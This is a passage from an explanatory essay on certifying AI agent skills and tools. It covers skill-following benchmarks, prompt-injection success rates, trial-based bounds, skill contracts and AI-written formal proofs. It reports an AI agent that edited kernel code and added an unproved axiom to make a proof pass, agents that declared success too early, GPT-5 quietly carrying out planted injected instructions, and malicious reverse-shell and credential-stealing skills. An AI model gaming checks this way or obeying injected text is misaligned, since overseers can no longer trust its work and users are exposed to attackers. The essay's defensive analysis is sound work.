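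*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these effects with 79 real skills and 177 tasks. As is usual, the agent at first received only a skill's name, short description and file path, and had to decide whether to open the file. The table shows how often four of the eight models opened the right skill, and what share of its requirements they then met.

| Model | Opened the skill, Claude Code | Opened the skill, Codex | Requirements met, Claude Code | Requirements met, Codex |
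|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 88.1% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 62.5% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 68.4% | 59.0% | 30.4% |

No model met more than 63.8% of the requirements in either host. Agents follow more of a typical skill than this figure suggests, because Han and colleagues dropped every requirement that a strong model would meet without reading the skill. The differences between hosts are more informative. Moving from Claude Code to Codex doubled how often DeepSeek's model opened the skill and roughly halved the share of requirements that Qwen's model met.

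The number of installed skills also affects whether models open them. With one skill installed, the models mostly opened it when they should have. With ten, the weaker models often opened none, though going from ten to thirty made little further difference.

An earlier study, *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026), gave agents popular skills for making presentations, websites, posters, charts and reports. On average, the agents read the skill in about 48% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only about 20%. Explicitly telling the agents to use the skill raised the average to 94%, but they still skipped some steps and contradicted others. The gap between Opus 4.6 here and Opus 4.8 in the table may come from the newer model, the different tasks or both.

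The way a host presents a tool also affects what agents do with it. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared agents that received the same operations either as MCP tools or as typed commands, and found that the format alone could substantially change their behavior. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), adding the same MCP tools to a computer-use agent improved one model's results and worsened another's. The model that did worse ignored the spreadsheet tools, made up tool names and more often declared success too early.

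Model developers adjust their own instructions for this reason. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 instructions ruled out bullet points in reports unless the user asked for a list, while the Fable 5.1 instructions allow lists wherever these make complex content clearer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that the next version again behaves differently in a few ways, and lists "instructions written for earlier models" among its topics. A skill author faces the same problem with every vendor's models at once.

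### The 144 commands

Taneja and Weber measured how far an agent's commands depart from the document it follows. They drew 40 skills, one per publisher, from those that every scanner had rated clean, and had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 follow each one in a disposable container. They lost one skill because its output crashed the test software. They then used their own product's rule to classify every command the agent issued and every code block in the documents.

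| How the command relates to the document | Main run | Earlier run |
|---|---|---|
| Appears word for word | 2 (1.4%) | 3 (3.2%) |
| Recomposed, but of a class found in the document | 92 (63.9%) | 56 (60.2%) |
| Of a class found in none of the code blocks | 50 (34.7%) | 34 (36.6%) |
| Total | 144 commands, 39 skills | 93 commands, 40 skills |

The two runs agree closely, although nobody can recheck the earlier one because its software no longer exists.

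Most of the agent's recomposing was sensible. It added options, redirected output, split one step into three, or checked that a program was installed before using it. One document contained a single command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. When that command failed, the agent downloaded the script to a file and displayed the contents, which is more careful than the documented command. But saving the script to a file is also the first half of a sequence that the product's rule can't recognise, in which the download and the execution are separate steps. The rule missed all three such cases in Taneja and Weber's benchmark of reworded commands.

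The 50 commands in the last class are less alarming than they sound, because the rule classified all of them as generic shell commands and the agent never issued a command of a more severe class than the document contained. Taneja and Weber had also chosen only documents with at least one code block of a more specific class, such as an installer. If an installer is the only code in a document, even a command that lists the files in a folder falls outside the document's classes. The rule also gives a whole block the class of its most severe command, so a harmless command printed in the same block as an installer may not have counted as documented.

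The generic class could also contain dangerous commands in unfamiliar forms, because it includes commands that the rule fails to recognise. Taneja and Weber have released all the commands, so others can look for such cases.

The sample covers only one model and skills from about 1% of publishers, and the 50 commands came from only 14 of the 39 skills. The published confidence interval of 27.0% to 43.1% treats the commands as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. No attacker took part, and an attacker would try to produce the severe commands that never appeared in this sample.

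The evidence that agents rarely copy commands is much stronger. A host that allowed only the command strings printed in a skill's document would have blocked 142 of the 144.

### What survives of a certificate

Suppose a certificate lists the classes of action that a document instructs. Call this set *K*(*d*), and let *K*(*r*) be the classes of action in a particular run *r*. The certificate predicts what the agent will do only if

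*K*(*r*) ⊆ *K*(*d*) for every run *r*.

In 14 of the 39 skills, a single run was enough to break this condition. The list can still help someone decide whether to install the skill, since 705 skills rated clean contained forbidden instructions. But it describes only the file, not what an agent does with it. Bhardwaj's soundness theorem for SkillFortify avoids this difficulty by leaving out the model's behaviour.

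The safety argument for containment enforced by the host is stronger because it doesn't depend on the tool's written instructions. The host refuses undeclared actions whether the agent copied them from the instructions, recomposed them or made them up.

However, the permissions have to let agents improvise. If a host had derived them from the classes in each document's code blocks, it would have refused or queried those 50 commands, nearly all of them probably harmless. Authors would soon respond by declaring permission to run any shell command, which would leave very little containment. It seems better to restrict what commands can affect than which commands the agent may run. A sandbox could let the agent run any command, but only inside the project folder and with access to a few named servers.

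A prohibition written into a skill, such as "never upload this file", probably lowers the risk, but nobody could base a certificate on it. In the *Skill-Use* tests, models that had opened a skill respected between 46% and 72% of its prohibitions, depending on the model and host. Han and colleagues deliberately built tasks in which the forbidden shortcut was tempting, so models should do better in ordinary use. But in Claude Code the lowest scores were for skills about security and compliance, where prohibitions matter most.

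### How descriptions sway a model's choice

A tool can influence an agent before the agent calls it. When several tools could do a job, the model chooses among them by their names, descriptions and lists of arguments, since it normally can't inspect their code.

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to only a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often. Both models are now old. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested models on groups of servers that did the same thing. The server whose description met the paper's quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% if the choices had been evenly split.

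That is reasonable if the descriptions are accurate, but often they aren't. Of the 10,831 MCP servers in the same study, 3,449 had descriptions that gave the wrong meaning for an argument, and 3,093 had descriptions that left out what the tool returns. Most of this looks like carelessness, since developers tend to write the code first and the description last. But a dishonest author can meet the quality standard as easily as an honest one, so a model's preference for clear descriptions doesn't protect the user.

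A proof about a tool may have no effect, because an agent that can choose between a certified payment tool and an uncertified one with a better description may well choose the uncertified one. The host should therefore remove any tools that the user's rules don't allow before the model sees the list.

### How outputs sway a model's next step

Indirect prompt injection can also reach an agent through a tool's output. Such attacks sometimes worked in every recent measurement, but their success rates vary enormously.

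In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 test scenarios and on models from several developers, so the models share some weaknesses.

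*INFUSE* (2026) reports a much higher average, with 19.6% of attacked runs compromised, though its models include some old and small ones. In its tests, GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's request in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the finished work would usually have seen nothing wrong.

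Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports figures from Anthropic's documentation, based on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases, against Fable 5 in 2.8%, against Mythos 5 in 2.6% and against Opus 5 in 2.0%. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the external test.

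The setting can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered that rate to 57.1%.

Falling attack rates are very welcome, but they can't serve as a premise in a proof.

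### Repeated trials instead of proof

If nobody can prove what an agent will do with a document, the obvious alternative is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is large, a long clean record is unlikely. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the record can't rule out at 95% confidence:

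*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

As a rule of thumb, when *n* independent runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, so its limit is about 2.3%, if the scenarios count as independent runs.

The 25.9% figure means that ten runs without a failure are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. This is why Taneja and Weber consider their own product's default of ten approvals far too low. People often misread the figure as the chance that the eleventh run will fail. That chance would be 1 in 12, or about 8.3%, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand.

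Failures can also add up when the rate per action is low. At 0.5% per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions without supervision should fail about five times, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%. When many tools are tested, some can pass by luck. If 100 skills each had a true failure rate of 5%, about five of them would pass 59 trials in a row.

The trials have to resemble the use they are meant to justify. Taneja and Weber point out that their gate's record doesn't meet this condition, because a human approves each action that counts toward the ten. A clean record may be due to the reviewer rejecting bad commands rather than to the agent's reliability, and the gate removes the reviewer once the record is long enough. The runs are also correlated, since the agent keeps doing similar things to the same resource. Trials in a sandbox with no reviewer would give better evidence.

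### When the bound lapses

A bound from trials applies only to the conditions of those trials. If the user switches to another model, *p* changes, and the old trials no longer give a reliable bound on it. The host matters too, since Qwen's model would have produced quite different results in Claude Code and in Codex. A test certificate should therefore name the model and its version, the host, the other installed tools and the tasks used, and the host should treat the certificate as expired when any of these changes. That will happen often, because developers release new models every few months. Rerunning 299 trials is feasible for a popular skill, but perhaps not for every skill in a registry of 48,000.

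Testing is harder when the agent faces an attacker. Trials estimate the average failure probability over the inputs the tester drew. An attacker looks for an input on which the agent's probability of failure is close to 1, and one such input among a billion has almost no effect on the average. So an agent can complete 299 runs on ordinary web pages without failing and still be certain to fail on a page that someone wrote to make it fail.

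Even testing with real attacks gives a bound only for attackers of similar skill and persistence. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, as the figures for Opus 4.6 illustrate. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts, but they needed 200. Presumably, nearly every attack failed on some test cases, while attacks on others succeeded quickly. The success rate for a single attempt is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for many, and a tester has to measure both.

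*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) states these conditions explicitly. Its certificate covers whether an agent picks a suitable tool from an open registry, and it specifies a probability distribution for the tools that strangers add. Each trial starts with a pool of 300 tools and lasts ten rounds. In each round, a language model writes five new tools, taking into account the agent's previous choice, then a search step selects ten candidates and the agent picks one. The trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

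After 1,000 trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate was at most about 20%, with 95% confidence, in two of the five kinds of test. In one, the new tools carried labels such as "v2" or "[official]". In the other, near-copies displaced the suitable tool from the ten candidates in 89% of trials. When the search step always included a suitable tool, the upper limit on the success rate was still below 50%.

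The 20% figure is less bad than it sounds, because an agent that chose correctly 85% of the time would get through all ten rounds in about 20% of trials if the rounds were independent. The four models tested were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The result is an upper limit on success, which can show that an agent is unreliable, but a user deciding whether to install a tool needs a lower limit.

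The distribution chosen largely determines the result. Yeon and colleagues note that if the new tools didn't adapt to the agent's previous choice, the limit would be close to the agent's performance on a clean pool. A vendor could therefore declare a milder distribution and get a flattering certificate for the same agent, even if the statistics were flawless.

### Contracts that test whether the agent followed the skill

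A host can check during each run whether an agent is following a skill, instead of predicting what the agent will do with it. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 agent systems and 51 papers and describes a common design for these checks, the "verifiable skill contract". The paper starts from the observation that loading a skill doesn't show that the agent followed it. For instance, when Claude opens the instructions in Anthropic's PDF skill, the record shows only that Claude read the file.

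In this design, the skill comes with criteria that a program can test, and a separate verifier checks them against evidence from the run, excluding the agent's own report. The verifier returns one of four results: passed, failed, inconclusive or verifier error. The last two are useful because missing evidence could otherwise be mistaken for success. Xia and colleagues found complete versions of the design mainly in research systems.

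*ContractSkill* (2026) describes a strict version for agents that use websites. Each step of a skill specifies a page element, an action, the action's arguments and a statement that must be true afterwards. A verifier that doesn't use a language model then checks things like the web address, the text on the page and the values in a form. If a step fails, the verifier reports whether the element was missing, the page was in the wrong state, or the action finished without the expected result, so a repair can target that step.

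This works for procedures with visible results, but a skill may also contain advice that no simple test can capture, such as "keep the summary clear". *Skill-V* (2026) therefore keeps the prose and pairs it with an executable list of required steps, forbidden behaviours, and conditions that must hold before and after the skill runs. Both parts have version numbers so that a revised test can't change the skill's meaning unnoticed.

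Choosing good evidence takes experience. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a production system in which a deployment service once accepted a request before the running program had changed. An agent that relied on the service's reply would have reported success too soon. The deployment skill's contract now requires evidence of which version is running and whether it is healthy. The system's developers acknowledge that some of the system's prohibitions are still not enforced by anything outside the agent.

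Some verifiers are language models. *SIGIL* (2026) describes a system that translates skills into structured programs and measures the share of a skill's instructions that each run satisfied. GPT-5 judges every instruction, even those that the program's structure already enforces. The result therefore depends on the judge's version as well as the agent's, and text planted in the run's record might mislead both models. The *Skill-Use* benchmark reduces this risk by using fixed rules wherever possible. When it needs a model, the model answers one yes-or-no question at a time and receives only the relevant evidence.

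An author could ship such a contract with a skill, and the host could run the checks after each step. The results would give the user evidence about the current run, whichever model was in use, but would not guarantee anything about the next run. A check that runs after a payment or an email is too late to stop it, so those steps also need a check beforehand.

A pass means only that the agent followed the skill's instructions. The cloned skills that Zenity Labs found contained instructions to run a program that stole credentials, and an agent that followed them exactly would have satisfied any contract the attacker wrote. The host therefore still has to enforce containment separately.

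Such checks can help the user even when security isn't at stake. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent had opened the right skill with runs of the same tasks without any skills installed. When the agent followed the skill well, it completed more of the task than it did without one. When its score for following the skill fell below about half, it completed less, probably because it had committed to a method that it didn't carry through. A host that detects early that the agent has strayed from the procedure might do better to restart the task without the skill.

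## Who writes the specification and what a proof costs

Necula and Lee considered proof generation the weak part of their scheme, and proofs about programs remained laborious to produce for decades. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets a formal specification. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, and lists the effort of writing proofs by hand as the method's main disadvantage. seL4's developers estimated their own effort at about 20 person-years.

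### How far AI has lowered the cost

AI agents can now do most of this work. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. This took 102 days, including building a framework for the proofs, or a little over half a person-year if both worked on nothing else. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the two proofs establish different things. The agents also needed a lot of expert guidance. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper, and they had to make the agents reason about files and directories, because the agents otherwise wrote unmanageable specifications about individual disk blocks.

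*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that runs Claude Fable 5 as a team of agents. In tests by its developers, most of whom work at Amazon, EasyProver proved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. These results are only indirect evidence about agent tools. A competition problem fits in a few lines, mathematicians agree on what it means, and it never changes. A script that downloads a web page depends on a language runtime, several libraries, an operating system and a remote server. Few of these have a formal description, and a tool's dependencies may change every week.

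When Ganguly and colleagues gave EasyProver a sample of statements about Rust programs, it proved only 52.7% of them. The limit of 30 minutes per statement may explain some of the failures.

Other results about programs vary as widely. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write and verify a whole project with many files. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a model trained with a program verifier's verdicts as its reward.

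| Benchmark | Task | AI system | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Prove or disprove properties of 189 small programs | Claude Fable 5 in EasyProver | 100% |
| NTP4VC | Prove or disprove 600 conditions from program verification | Claude Fable 5 in EasyProver | 99.5% |
| AEGIS | Prove 2,000 statements about Rust programs | Claude Fable 5 in EasyProver | 52.7% |
| Vero | Write 43 projects and prove every specification | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 62.8% |
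| DafnyBench | Write verified programs in Dafny | The model trained with a verifier | 93.5% |

Progress has been fast. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score for restoring missing proof hints in DafnyBench programs rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89%. In a January 2026 study, specialised provers proved at most 3% of the NTP4VC conditions.

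The AEGIS programs are still simpler than many skill scripts. They solve puzzles from the programming site LeetCode, and Ganguly and colleagues excluded programs that keep state or use hash tables, which Python scripts use constantly as dictionaries. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks for the proof assistant Coq also left out concurrency and shared memory, which make real software hard to verify.

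Large projects are harder to verify too. GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the individual specifications in Vero but completed only 27 of the 43 projects, and a project with even one unproved specification may still contain the bug that the proof would have ruled out. However, tool authors can change their code to make the proof easier. In five of Vero's test runs, agents replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and met all 250 specifications. When they had to keep the original code, they met 201. The slower algorithm is usually fast enough for agent tools.

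Proofs that take little effort to write can be long. The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, whereas the packet-filter proofs of 1996 were about three times the size of the code they verified. Nobody has to read these proofs, but every machine that installs a tool would have to check the tool's proof. EasyProver's proofs about Rust programs had a median length of 104 lines, which should be easy to check.

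The work a proof takes also depends on what it establishes. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of Necula's, points out that proving that results are correct often takes the most effort, while a safe programming language automates most of the checking for memory safety.

Even a long proof can establish very little. One of EasyProver's proofs concerns a 67-line program that sorts the numbers at even positions of a list in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The 336-line proof file shows only that the program finishes without an error and returns as many numbers as it received. A program that returned the list unsorted would satisfy the same theorem.

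### A permission list that proves nothing

In 1996 the receiver wrote the policy, but in current schemes for skills, the skill's author writes the permission list that the host checks the code against, which makes the check easy to pass. Suppose the attacker who wrote the fake calculator with the reverse shell declares all nine permissions in Metere's scheme, with no limits on their targets. Let *E* be the effects of the skill's scripts, *D* the declared permissions and *C* the set of all permissions. Containment requires *E* ⊆ *D*. Here *D* = *C*, so every script meets this condition. The calculator's containment proof is therefore valid, even though the calculator gives the attacker control of the machine.

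Metere calls over-declaration "loud", because an operator can compare the declared list with the permissions a skill has used. For the fake calculator, that comparison comes too late, because the attack happens when the skill uses its permissions. The analyser already computes the code's effects, so a host could make the comparison before installation and cut the list down to what the code needs. This would help with careless authors, but it wouldn't stop the fake calculator, because its reverse shell needs network access and even the shortest accurate list includes that permission. Someone other than the skill's author has to decide that a calculator shouldn't have network access.

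### Standard policies and templates

One remedy is to have the host or registry publish the policy, as the kernel's designers did. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a similar arrangement for the answers that AI systems give, with tax calculations as one example. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. An answer *y* to an input *x* complies exactly when

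φ(*x*, *y*) = 1,

and the AI system has to supply a proof of compliance. The system's developer can't weaken the rule. Whether the authority wrote the right rule is a separate problem, which Avni and colleagues leave out of scope.

A single policy for all agent tools would have to allow nearly everything, because some tools make payments and others start processes. Templates for particular kinds of tool could be much narrower, for example:

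| Kind of tool | What the template allows |
|---|---|
| Calculator | No files, network or processes, and an answer within a fixed number of steps |
| Web reader | Requests to sites the user has approved, and writes to its own cache |
| Meeting notifier | Emails to an event's attendees, with only the title and the new time |
| Payment tool | Payments to listed payees, up to a cap the user sets |

The author would choose a template, and the host would show the choice at installation. An attacker could submit the fake calculator as a web reader, but the user might wonder why a calculator needs the web. The reverse shell would still fail the check, because a web reader is not allowed to start processes.

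Templates work best for limits on what a tool can access, since the same limits suit thousands of tools. They would also save a lot of work. By Li and colleagues' count, ClawHub has about 21,600 skills with executable code. Writing a separate specification for each would take about 36 person-years at three hours per skill, while writing fifty templates at a week each would take about one person-year.

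### How often drafted specifications are wrong

Templates are less useful for specifying correctness, because each tool computes something different. An AI could draft those specifications for people to review. For Soteria, He and colleagues had a language model draft the policy rules and tool contracts, then checked each policy clause by clause to confirm that the rules covered every enforceable restriction on changing data. For each of three benchmarks, this took a few hours and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. When they later audited the results, they still found that some rules misstated the policy and others were missing.

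In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a draft is right before anyone reviews it. They asked models to write formal specifications for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. Each specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject invalid or wrong ones. The tests included cases that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, and the other frontier models got between 51.1% and 57.8%, though newer models probably do better.

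One of their examples is a search for the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. If the specification requires only that the number at the returned position is 20, it also accepts position 3.

A specification that is too weak is easy to miss because the proof still succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look further. If the specification is too strict, a correct program fails and someone will investigate.

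Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show that passing a verifier can mean very little. They rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on a set of simple coding tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no formal guarantee about their results. Only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to the separate specification. This probably reflects the system's prompt, whose example contained no guarantee about results, more than the model's ability.

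Their own system accepts a program component only if at least one of its guarantees refers to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the translation to Rust, and errors in the tests.

An AI that reads the finished code while drafting a specification can also copy the code's bugs into it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models the requirements and code of 1,403 C programs, 903 of them faulty. Some faulty programs passed verification because the specification was too weak to expose the bug, or because it described what the code did instead of what it should have done. A method that reasoned about the programs in ordinary language better predicted whether they met their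 requirements. A tool author who asks an AI to specify a finished tool runs the same risk of copying bugs into the specification.

Reviewers miss errors as well. *Intent Formalization* describes a specification that experts had labelled "strong" until an automated check showed it was incomplete. In the same evaluation, automated checks found five other mistakes that the human reviewers had missed. AI reviewers are no substitute yet, since the one Agarwal and colleagues tried missed 26% of the failures their tests exposed. *Spec-Harness* (2026) adds that telling substantial specifications from trivial ones still depends on experts, who can't keep up with thousands of programs.

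A more reliable check is to test the specification with wrong answers. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes verification. Testing the specification with the list 5, 3, 7 and the answer 0 exposes the gap, because the specification accepts this wrong answer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that such tests caught weak specifications written by Claude Opus 4.5 that had passed the verifier.

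Ye and colleagues also let agents submit proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violates it. These proofs uncovered errors that manual review had missed. Known attacks could serve as the wrong answers for tool templates, so a good calculator template would have to reject the calculator with the reverse shell.

### The trusted base, piece by piece

A certificate with a good specification still depends on software and people that the proof doesn't cover. Each of the following has failed in at least one documented case.

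| Part | What it has to get right | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accept only valid proofs | Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in a proposed checker for the Linux kernel and forged certificates |
| Analyser | Miss nothing the code can do | The eBPF verifier recorded a value as 0 when it was 1, which let attackers reach kernel memory |
| Solver | Never rule out a violation that exists | In 2020, researchers confirmed more than 100 bugs that gave wrong answers in Z3 and a rival solver |
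| Model of the machine | Describe what the processor, operating system and libraries do | Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the formal model of RISC-V processors that the standard's own organisation adopted |
| Translator | Turn a program or model into logic without changing its meaning | They also found a bug in the software that exports this model to Lean |
| Host | Run the certified files and block undeclared calls | Four coding agents didn't check that they had received the plugin version they requested |
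| Author of the specification | Write the rule that people intended | He and colleagues had to correct rules that misstated the policy |

A proof can sometimes remove a part from this list. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the compiled kernel instead of its source code, so a compiler error can't invalidate it. They couldn't remove the model of the machine, so they compared it with an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated chip, and proved that the model allowed each result they observed. This is good evidence, but no set of tests covers everything a processor can do.

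AI-written proofs add the risk that an agent will change the problem when it can't solve it. One function in the xv6 kernel was impossible to prove correct because another function contained a bug. An agent working on the proof once edited the kernel's source code to get around this. On another attempt, it added the missing fact as an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the edit because the agent couldn't write to the official copy of the code, and they caught the axiom because an automatic report listed every axiom the theorem relied on. In Vero, the grader rejected proofs as cheating for 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to meet.

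EasyProver prevents these tricks by fixing the theorem statement before the proof search starts and accepting only axioms on an approved list. A host that checks certificates should likewise construct the theorem itself, from its own policy and the files it received, and reject any proof that uses an unapproved axiom.

### Who would pay

The people who install a tool get most of the benefit from a certificate, but the tool's author would do most of the work, often for a tool that is free. Most skill authors don't even list the tools their skills use, which takes a single line, and few would produce a proof without a clear reward. Metere's host offers little reward, because moving from the "tested" level to a proof doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

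Registries are better placed to pay for proofs, since they could run a prover once for all their users. Large customers could also demand proofs from vendors, especially for tools that move money. Metere suggests fully mechanised proofs for products that need formal security certification, such as a high Common Criteria rating. Vendors of such products already pay for evaluations. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* imagines a future market in which AI agents sell skills to competitors who have good reason to distrust them. Sellers in that market would have a reason to supply proofs.

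The main alternative to a certificate is a sandbox, which restricts what a tool can do without requiring a proof. The essay argues that verified code can run without monitoring, and that a sandbox can't establish that a tool's results are correct and usually can't block leaks through timing. When a tool misbehaves, a sandbox can often only halt it, perhaps halfway through a job. These are good reasons to certify a payment tool, but a sandbox is probably enough for most free skills.

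As of December 2026, no major registry or protocol appears to require checkable safety certificates. ClawHub relies on scans. The Model Context Protocol lets servers describe their tools in annotations, but these are optional and need no evidence. Metere's host has a format for proofs but doesn't require them, even in its strict mode. Tool authors therefore gain almost nothing by certifying a tool, and hosts have few certified tools to prefer. A registry could start to change this by publishing a few templates and labelling the tools that meet them. The Agent Plugins format would be a natural place to record the result.
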